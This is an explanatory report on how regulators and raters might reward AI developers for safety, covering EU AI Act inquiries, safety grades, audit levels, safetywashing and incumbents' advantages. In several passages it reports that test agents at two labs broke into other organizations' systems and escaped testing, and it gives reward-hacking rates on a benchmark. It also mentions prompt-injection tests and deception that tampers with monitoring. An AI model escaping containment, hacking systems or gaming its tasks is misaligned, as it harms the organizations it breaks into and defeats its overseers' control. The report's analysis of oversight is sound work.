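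It is less clear how binding the requests were. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv reports that companies are legally obliged to answer, but that the Commission has to send a second request before it can fine a company for not answering. The Commission can also test a model itself, order a company to take specific measures and, as a last resort, fine it for breaking the Act.

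The Commission said on September 1 that more than 30 companies had received requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, later put the numbers at about ten for safety and about 20 for copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among them.

On November 6 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. The Commission also asked how the two companies had changed their safety practices since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents as the law required, but that the Commission had learned of some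 from the press. She added that companies themselves were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. By late November the Commission had not publicly announced a formal investigation or a fine under these rules.

The incidents also exposed a possible gap in the law. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Signing the code cannot settle that question, because a voluntary code does not extend the Commission's legal powers.

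### Has signing made a difference?

OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted every chapter of the code and have still faced two rounds of questions. But they had the best-known incidents, so the AI Office would probably have questioned them early even if they had not signed. Measuring the benefit of signing would require comparing signatories with non-signatories that had similar models and records. The Commission has not published a full list of the companies questioned, so outsiders cannot even count how many of them had signed.

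The known criteria for deciding which companies received requests concern their conduct more than whether they signed the code. According to Mondaq, the copyright requests went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers had received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. Signing may help indirectly, since signatories belong to a taskforce that the AI Office chairs and so have more chances to talk to it.

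The AI Office has good reason to supervise selectively. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, including 34 on its compliance team and 38 on its safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Most of the best-known companies in that group have signed the code, so if the office supervised signatories more lightly, it would ask less of the companies Touzet wants it to watch most closely.

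### Rewarding compliance or rewarding excellence

The Commission says the code neither creates new obligations nor extends existing ones. If so, a signatory that follows the whole code meets only the legal minimum, and the lighter supervision it receives is part of what Kolieb calls compliance regulation. If Meta is right that the code goes far beyond the Act, signatories do more than the law requires, and lighter supervision is partly a reward for that.

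The Act's general wording makes the dispute hard to settle. Its article on systemic risk requires developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods but does not mention outside evaluators, and the preamble mentions external testing only "as appropriate". The code is more specific about outside evaluation. In November, Virkkunen described the use of outside experts to test very capable models as an obligation under the Act itself. Signatories that use outside evaluators are going beyond their legal duty only if courts reject her reading. If courts accept it, Meta has to use them too.

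Even on Meta's view, the reward does not grow with performance. Suppose one developer signs and does exactly what the code requires. A second signs and also lets outside testers publish everything they find. A third does everything the second does but doesn't sign. The Commission promises the first two the same supervision, and the third may face more questions than either. A pyramid of supports would give the second developer an extra reward and also recognize the third.

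A practical argument for treating the third developer differently is that when companies follow the same code, the AI Office can compare their reports more easily and spend less time working out what each one did. Lighter supervision is then a reward for being easier to check, which is reasonable as long as the office does check. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, three civil-society groups and several researchers warn that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

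The code could still raise standards over time. The AI Office will review it at least every two years and could add practices that the leading developers have already adopted. American nursing homes changed in a similar way, when others came to follow the homes that had stopped using restraints. A developer that expects this may try a new safeguard early, so that the next version of the code suits its methods. It may also keep quiet about a safeguard it does not want to become compulsory.

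Lighter supervision is at least easy to reverse. If a signatory turns out to be careless, the AI Office can question it again or test its model without waiting for a legislature to repeal a law.

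## Public ratings, praise and safety-washing

Praise is the easiest reward to give an AI developer, because anyone can give it without a new law. Braithwaite exempted informal praise from his case against rewards, but a published rating can be worth money to a company. The company may then turn to safety-washing, which means gaining a reputation or reward for safety without a matching reduction in risk. The main company ratings are based largely on what developers publish about themselves. In summer 2026, the two top-rated companies each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems.

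### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, which also proposed the strict-liability bill, grades AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. They worked from public documents and a survey of the companies. The institute averaged their grades on the American university scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and a C 2.0.

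The table sets the July results beside those from the previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
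| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | F (0.33) |

Small differences in these grades mean little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03. If all seven experts graded all six areas and each area counted equally, each company would have 42 grades, and lowering about four of them by one step would account for the change. The gap between the top three companies and the rest is much harder to dismiss. But even the top three scored no higher than a D+ on existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping control of very capable AI.

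The grades show little sign so far that the pressure works. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved its score. However, the institute raised the number of indicators from 35 to 37, and the experts may have become stricter, so a lower score does not prove that a company became less careful.

A company can also raise its grade by sharing information, which 10 of the 37 indicators concern. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and they took the last four places. They may be less careful than the others, or the experts may have marked them down because their safety work was not public. Mistral, which releases its models for anyone to download, said the index did not suit its way of developing them. The institute's experts judge AI companies from outside, whereas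 INPO's inspectors worked inside the nuclear plants they graded.

### Scoring what companies promise

The nonprofit SaferAI scored only developers' safety frameworks, the policies in which they explain how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Twelve companies had published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul.

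The researchers drew 65 criteria from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They divided these into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and governance, meaning who makes and checks decisions. A framework scored 0 percent on a criterion it never mentioned and 100 percent on one that it met to the highest possible standard. A firm commitment earned more than a phrase such as "we may consider".

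Anthropic came first with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, the Emirati company G42 with 24, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. The other seven scored from 8 percent (Cohere) to 18 percent, and the overall median was 18. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. None promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

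Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company could score 54 percent, three times the median, by adopting the best provision that any of the twelve already has on each criterion. This is a good answer to developers that call stricter commitments impractical. But a few lawyers could also triple a typical company's score by copying other companies' policies while its engineers went on testing models as before, and imitating safety work this way takes even less effort than running tests carelessly.

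The researchers acknowledge that they score whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good or whether the company keeps it. They warn that public scoring may encourage companies to make promises for the sake of their reputation. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

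California's SB 53 makes empty promises riskier, because it allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. But a company can also avoid the fine by promising less, which pushes cautious lawyers toward vague commitments even when a public score rewards specific ones. A regulator that uses both scores and fines therefore needs to set some minimum content for the frameworks.

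### How deeply did the auditor look?

A grade would be more informative if it showed how thoroughly someone had checked the company's claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | A few weeks or months of testing one system from outside, some internal information and a few interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
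| 2: Moderate | Months of deeper access to systems, internal records and staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: High | Access to all models and decisions over several years, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: Very high | Continuous verification, including of the computing hardware, and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

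A company might claim that it released a model only after the model passed its tests for hacking ability. The institute's experts and SaferAI can check whether the company published a rule requiring this. A Level 1 auditor can run separate tests on the model but largely has to trust the company's account of its procedures. A Level 2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests, reads the records of the release decision and confirms that the model on sale is the one the company tested. Only a Level 3 auditor could say with confidence that the company had no other major model that skipped the tests.

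A good result for one product can also mislead people about the company. Developers have unreleased versions and internal tools, some with wider permissions and weaker safeguards than the public product. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

They recommend Level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 still need new technology. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold in Illinois's audit law, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2 percent of revenue. The estimates are very uncertain. Some co-authors also work for organizations that evaluate or insure AI systems, which could gain from wider auditing.

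### Incentives beyond reputation

Brundage and colleagues regard public pressure as a stopgap and propose several stronger incentives:

- Governments should quickly settle whether insurers may exclude harm caused by AI from their policies. Businesses that knew they had to bear or insure these risks would have a financial reason to choose audited models.
- Government buyers should require an audit at a stated level, especially for health care and defense.
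- Legislatures could make audits compulsory for the largest developers.
- A new body should inspect the auditors and be able to revoke their accreditation, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for firms that audit American public companies.

Government contracts fit the pyramid of supports well. They are worth far more to a developer than a good public rating, and the government can switch suppliers at the next renewal if the developer's standards slip. But they have no effect on developers that don't sell to the government, and they work only if the government is willing to do without a popular product.

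The co-authors are more cautious about legal protection. They think the case for it is strongest where users deliberately misuse a model in ways that good safeguards could not have prevented. They say that giving developers broad protection in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off.

### When a safety score measures capability

Testing models directly avoids some of the problems of grading documents, but a safety test may measure something other than safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues examined this by using a statistical method, principal component analysis, to combine dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one measure of general capability. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by general capability. A correlation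 of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Model capability had a correlation of about 0.8 with scores on two well-known benchmarks: ETHICS, which tests moral judgments, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A company could therefore raise its scores on both by building a more capable model. Some other measures, including several of bias, had little relationship with capability. On a test of hazardous knowledge, more capable models did worse because they knew more.

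Suppose a company's last model scored 60 on a safety benchmark and its new one scores 72. If models as capable as the new one typically score 70, only two of the 12 points could reflect extra safety work. The other ten are still useful, since people benefit from a more truthful model whatever the reason. But the company already had commercial reasons to make that improvement, and the same gain in capability may have made the model more dangerous if misused. A reward for safety should depend on how far a model scores above others of similar capability.

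Ren's figures describe older models, and newer ratings use different tests. On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index counts both because a model that refused everything would otherwise get the best score. The company also plots the safety scores against its measure of intelligence, so readers can look for the pattern Ren found.

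In the same month, Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks. Its results, reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, show how much a ranking depends on the choice of test. One test measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without completing its task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this least, at 0.8 percent, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8 percent. Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon did best on another test, which measured whether attackers could manipulate a model through instructions hidden in the material it reads. Attackers succeeded against it 2.3 percent of the time within 15 attempts.

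A company can therefore advertise whichever result suits it. A single combined score would make this harder, but it would also let a good result on one hazard hide a bad result on another. For a regulator, a minimum score on each hazard would be safer than an average.

### The incidents of 2026

The institute stopped collecting evidence for its July grades on June 3, so the summer's incidents came too late to affect them. The incidents are therefore a rough test of what the grades could predict. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers whose agents broke into other organizations' systems, had the highest and second-highest grades.

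A critic could conclude that the ratings had failed. OpenAI had just ranked first in risk assessment, partly because of its broad range of tests, but the attack began in one of its own tests. A framework or survey answer would not have shown whether the barriers around that test worked. A Level 1 audit might also have missed the weakness if it examined only the public product.

Defenders can reply that the best-rated companies search harder for problems and disclose more of what they find. Both companies also have unusually capable agents, and a weaker model might have failed to break into anything. Silence from xAI or DeepSeek therefore does not show that their tests are better contained.

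The timing of the disclosures only partly supports this defense. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Anthropic's July 30 announcement concerned tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, but its controls had not prevented the breaches, and the public learned of the earliest tests only months later.

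A C+ is a mediocre grade, and OpenAI's first place in risk assessment also came with a C+. The experts had not said that either company was safe, so people who treated the leaders' rank as a certificate of safety were reading too much into it. Incidents at two companies are too few to show whether good grades generally go with fewer accidents, but they do show that a high rank is a poor reason to stop checking how a company runs its tests.

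The newest index, from Artificial Analysis, would not have settled the matter either. The company refers to recent incidents in which models did harm while persistently pursuing their goals. But the first version of its index tests how models respond to harmful requests from users, and leaves malicious use of software tools for a later version. A model could refuse every harmful request and still break into a computer while carrying out a legitimate task.

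### Why a low incident count is a bad target

Rewarding developers that report few incidents can favor those that monitor their agents poorly. For example, two companies might test their agents equally often. Company A has 10 serious incidents a year, and its monitoring detects eight. Company B has 20 and detects two. If both report every incident they detect, B gets the reward although it had twice as many incidents.

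The reward would then make A less safe. Without lying, A could match B's record by cutting its monitoring until it found only two of its 10 incidents. Some OSHA worksites had a similar problem with rewards for reporting no injuries.

An auditor could correct for this by secretly staging 20 harmless mock incidents at each company to measure how well it detects them. If A found 16 and B found two, their detection rates would be 80 and 10 percent. Dividing each company's reported incidents by its detection rate would give an estimate of 10 real incidents at A and 20 at B. The estimates would be rough, especially for B, and the mock incidents would have to resemble real ones. But A would now gain by improving its monitoring.

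The regulator could also reward a company for quickly finding an incident, telling the victims and correcting the cause. It should still penalize the carelessness that led to a serious breach, since disclosure does not undo the harm. A company that reported promptly could receive a smaller penalty than one that concealed a similar incident.

### The pause commitment

Anthropic's best-known safety promise was not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company replaced its safety policy with a third version. Semafor reported that month that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

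A serious argument for the change is that if only the most careful developer stops, its rivals continue, and the most capable models may soon belong to companies with worse safeguards. But a promise to pause matters most when competitors are close behind, because the company is then most tempted to continue. If leads last only weeks, the new condition may rarely require a pause.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting alternative.

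These four companies also have the institute's four highest overall grades. As with incidents, this is partly because a company cannot break a promise it never made. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have not published a full safety framework, so a rating that punished only broken promises would favor them.

Even so, the headline grades barely reflected the retreat. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ in December to B- in July, although the experts criticized the new policy and urged the company to restore the commitment. The experts may have given it credit for other parts of the policy, such as its plans for outside audits. SaferAI's 34 percent is for a version of the policy that Anthropic has since replaced. Anyone who relies on either rating needs to know which promises a company has withdrawn, but Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily tell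 an improvement from a retreat when companies don't explain why they changed their policies.

### Credit for signing

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gave companies public credit before anyone had checked their work. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. They agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported that month, but it has no legal force.

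All six received the same recognition, although two months earlier the institute had given Anthropic a C+ and xAI an F. It did not grade Nvidia, whose framework SaferAI had scored at 16 percent. The RAND team had criticized Performance Track for much the same fault, giving equal recognition to companies that performed differently.

Early praise can be useful if it gets a reluctant company to accept an outside auditor, and a public promise gives critics something to hold the company to. A signing ceremony does the public little harm if a signatory later fails to keep its promise. The harm would be much greater if Congress treated the accord as a reason not to pass a law, because the companies would then have avoided binding rules just by signing.

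Under the timetable that the companies accepted in December, an auditor would have less than two months before the board committees review compliance. That is enough time for a Level 1 audit of one system, but probably not for a Level 2 audit, which takes months. The White House could limit its next round of praise to companies that publish their audit level and a summary the auditor has confirmed is fair.

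## Do rewards favor the companies already ahead?

All six companies that signed the White House accord are large, and most of the rewards proposed for AI developers would suit companies like them. A reward can help incumbents, the companies already established in a market, in four ways:

- An audit or certificate has fixed costs, which take a larger share of a small company's revenue.
- The standards may follow what the leading companies already do.
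- A new company has no record of good performance to show.
- Legal protection is worth most to a company that faces large claims.

The best evidence is about fixed costs, but it comes from compulsory rules in other industries. A voluntary reward should harm small companies less than a compulsory rule would, unless customers or governments start to insist that companies earn it.

### How an audit can hurt a rival

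Suppose a law requires two AI companies to pay for a $1 million audit every year.

| | Large developer | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $20 million |
| Audit as a share of revenue | 0.01% | 5% |
| Profit before the audit | $2 billion | $800,000 |
| Profit after the audit | $1.999 billion | −$200,000 |

The start-up will have to close unless investors cover its losses. If half of its business then moves to the large developer, which keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit, the developer gains $3 million from an audit that cost it $1 million. The developer would have reason to support the law even if the audits made nobody safer.

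Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, pointed out that it can be profitable even if the rival stays in business. Suppose a rule adds 4 cents to a small company's cost of answering a query and 1 cent to the large developer's. If the market price rises by 3 cents, the large developer earns 2 cents more on every query. *Raising rivals' fixed costs* extends the argument to costs that do not depend on sales, including those from regulation. In many markets with few sellers, a company can profit by driving rivals out this way even if its own costs rise as much as theirs or more. The large developer in the example would still come out ahead if its own audit cost $2 million.

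Research on existing regulations supports part of this theory. *Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (Singla, 2023) uses machine learning to estimate what American regulations cost companies from 1970 to 2018. Rising costs reduced sales, employment and profitability at small firms and increased them at large ones. *Measuring the impact of regulation on small firms* (2014) notes that a rule with mostly fixed costs burdens small firms more, but that this may not need special attention if the total cost is small enough.

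Compliance could burden a start-up growing into a serious rival more than either a tiny company or an incumbent. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* describes research by Trebbi and Zhang, which found that the share of labor costs firms spend on compliance rises until a firm has about 500 employees, then falls. At its peak, the share is 40 to 50 percent higher than at the smallest firms.

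Customers can add to the advantage of large companies. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, tracked the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites when the EU began enforcing its privacy law, the GDPR, in 2018. Within a week, websites' use of these suppliers for EU residents fell by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 percent. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of the year, but the effect on advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely, persisted.

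Unlike the companies that had to obey these laws, a start-up can refuse a voluntary audit. But it must pay for an audit or lose customers if hospitals buy only audited models, or if governments require audits from their suppliers, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

Performance Track set fewer goals for small sites, and VPP applies a more lenient injury-rate standard to them. These concessions suggest that officials expected small sites to struggle, but they don't show how many joined. A small site may also belong to a big company. Lockheed Martin and DuPont both had member sites in Performance Track, and those sites could get help from a head office, which an independent factory doesn't have.

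For a company that trains frontier models, the audit fee is minor. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024. One, an economist, dismissed the idea of regulatory barriers to entry in an industry with "billion-dollar training runs". A $1 million audit would add 0.1 percent to the cost of such a run. Fixed costs matter more to companies that make smaller models or build applications on other companies' models. Brundage and colleagues warn that a start-up unable to manage even a basic audit might not launch its product.

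Auditors may be harder to find than the money to pay them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff assessing the safety of frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic already had ongoing relationships with outside evaluators, who choose their work partly by how risky a model is and how much they can learn from it. A newcomer with a modest model might have to wait for an audit, and until then it could not earn a reward that depended on one.

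### Whose practices become the standard

A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. Such a law would cost them little extra, while their competitors would have to catch up. Suppose each leading developer employs 50 people to find weaknesses in its own models by attacking them, and a certificate requires such a team. A start-up that hired an outside firm to run the same tests would not qualify, even if its model were just as safe.

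Trade associations wanted more influence over certification under SB 813. TechNet suggested that California build on the work of established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Engineers at AI companies know which safeguards are practical, but a start-up with ten engineers can seldom spare one for years of committee meetings, so the largest companies are likely to dominate the discussion. Some of the experts told Wei and colleagues that large companies may also have more control over what trade associations decide.

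Standards can also exclude open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models. Ball notes that these developers often cannot monitor their models for illicit requests. Users can run the models on their own computers and remove the safeguards. A certificate that required monitoring would therefore favor companies that keep their model weights private. The requirement could be justified if unmonitored models cause more harm, but the advantage would still go mainly to the leading American developers.

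Smaller companies lobby for advantages too. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned Cédric O, a former French official with a stake in the start-up Mistral. He lobbied for a provision that would exempt Mistral from requirements in the EU's AI Act.

OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois audit law, which raises costs for other large companies but not for start-ups. This suggests that burdening small rivals is not always the reason large developers support audits.

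### Rewards for experience

Some rewards go only to organizations old enough to have a record. OSHA's VPP Elite honor is for long-standing members, and the EPA asked applicants to show past improvements. A newcomer cannot use the EU code's shortcut for models that add no risk, because it has no earlier model to compare with.

A short record can also be an advantage, because a new company has had little time to break the law or cause an accident. After the summer of 2026, almost any start-up had a cleaner record than OpenAI or Anthropic, though perhaps only because it had run fewer tests. The FDA's software plan was a reasonable compromise, because it gave certified newcomers a smaller exemption instead of none.

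### Protection for the companies with the most to lose

Suppose a safe harbor halves the cost of lawsuits for any developer that pays for a $1 million audit. A developer that expects $40 million a year in claims would save $20 million, so it buys the audit. A start-up that expects $200,000 in claims would save only $100,000, so it skips the audit and remains fully liable.

Open-weight developers, which Ball expects to be at a disadvantage in court, could also gain a lot from the protection. But it would help them only if they could meet the certificate's standards.

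Large developers do not all want such protection. OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on Illinois Senate Bill 3444.

### Has the industry captured AI policy?

Regulatory capture means that an industry steers regulation toward its own interests at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler, who formalized the idea in 1971, thought that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes AI as especially vulnerable to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. The R Street Institute's *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They’re Meant to Prevent* argues that fixed compliance costs help explain why technology companies call for AI regulation.

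Most of the experts that Wei and colleagues interviewed feared instead that the industry would obtain weak rules or none at all. Most did not think American AI policy had been captured, and only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One expert said that developers were not yet trying to build barriers because their products had not succeeded commercially. That reason no longer applies to the leading developers. The sample was also small, and it excluded people then working for developers of general-purpose AI.

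*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identified 249 examples, across 100 news articles, of tactics that can lead to regulatory capture. The most common kinds were shaping public debate and violating or stretching existing laws. Journalists choose stories for their news value, so the count cannot show how often companies use each tactic. The researchers also say they did not try to measure how far capture has gone.

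Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested a narrower worry, that companies gain control by flooding regulators with technical information. They examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. The researchers found little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture AI policy.

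But companies have other ways to reach officials. Wei and colleagues heard in 13 of their 17 interviews that advocacy, including private meetings and social events, was an important source of influence. They also cite a count showing that industry had hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.

If weak rules are the greater danger, a generous reward could itself be a result of regulatory capture. If developers persuade a legislature to offer legal protection for a voluntary audit instead of requiring one, they all benefit, including the small ones, and the public is worse off.

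### Reasons to accept some advantage

The strictest AI laws already leave out most small companies by setting thresholds for revenue or computing power. Ball warns that a fixed technical threshold will cover smaller companies as today's frontier technology becomes common. A revenue threshold avoids this problem but could miss a small company with a dangerous model.

A voluntary reward may weaken the competitive position of a company that does not take part, even though that company's own costs and legal duties stay the same. A large developer that saves $20 million on lawsuits could cut its prices, and a start-up outside the program would have to match them without the saving. A large reward can therefore affect competition even if the audit is cheap.

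Certification could help an unknown company earn customers' trust. A hospital may trust a famous developer by reputation but have no way to judge a start-up's model. A favorable report from a respected auditor would give the hospital a reason to consider the start-up, while adding less to its opinion of the famous developer. The report is useful to the hospital only if unsafe models fail the audit.

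Incumbents may also create most of the risk. Suppose a large developer's models cause $1 billion in expected harm a year and a start-up's cause $10 million. A reward that reduces harm by 10 percent prevents $100 million in harm at the large developer and $1 million at the start-up. If weaker competition costs customers $30 million in higher prices, the public still gains. But if the reward produces only better paperwork, customers pay the higher prices and harm does not fall.

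### Making rewards fairer to small companies

Governments could replace flat audit fees with a levy on revenue. At 0.02 percent, the large developer in the first example would pay $2 million and the start-up $4,000, enough to cover both audits. Brundage and colleagues list industry levies among the alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors, and think even a small levy could pay for many more audits. The start-up's staff would still have to spend time on the audit. Any other discount should shrink gradually as a company grows, since Trebbi and Zhang found that medium-sized firms bear the heaviest burden.

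Rewarding the model instead of the company's history would let a newcomer qualify with its first product. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the senator who introduced SB 813 agreed in 2025 that certifiers should assess specific models and applications. Ball prefers to regulate the company because developers change their models almost weekly and because their internal practices also create risks. A certifier could examine both the model and the company's current practices without considering the company's age.

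Open standards would also help, especially if they specify results. A standard could limit how often attackers get past a model's safeguards and let each developer decide how to meet that limit. The start-up with an outside testing team could then pass. For the body that oversees auditors, Brundage and colleagues want a board with significant representation from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

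California bans fees that depend on an audit's result, but auditors still rely on repeat business. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors not to depend on any single client, and note that other industries often cap one client's share at 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's annual fees. An auditor whose only clients were six equally large developers would receive almost 17 percent of its fees from each. It could reduce that share by taking on smaller developers, so a cap would give auditors a reason to serve newcomers.

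Expiry dates prevent an incumbent from relying on an old certificate, as England's outstanding schools could. But every renewal repeats the fixed cost. Two $1 million audits a year would cost the start-up 10 percent of its revenue and the large developer 0.02 percent. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a certificate could lapse when the model or its safeguards change materially, while auditors review slower-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year. A start-up that seldom changed its model would then need fewer checks than a company that released models often. The AI industry has not agreed how large a change should trigger a new check.
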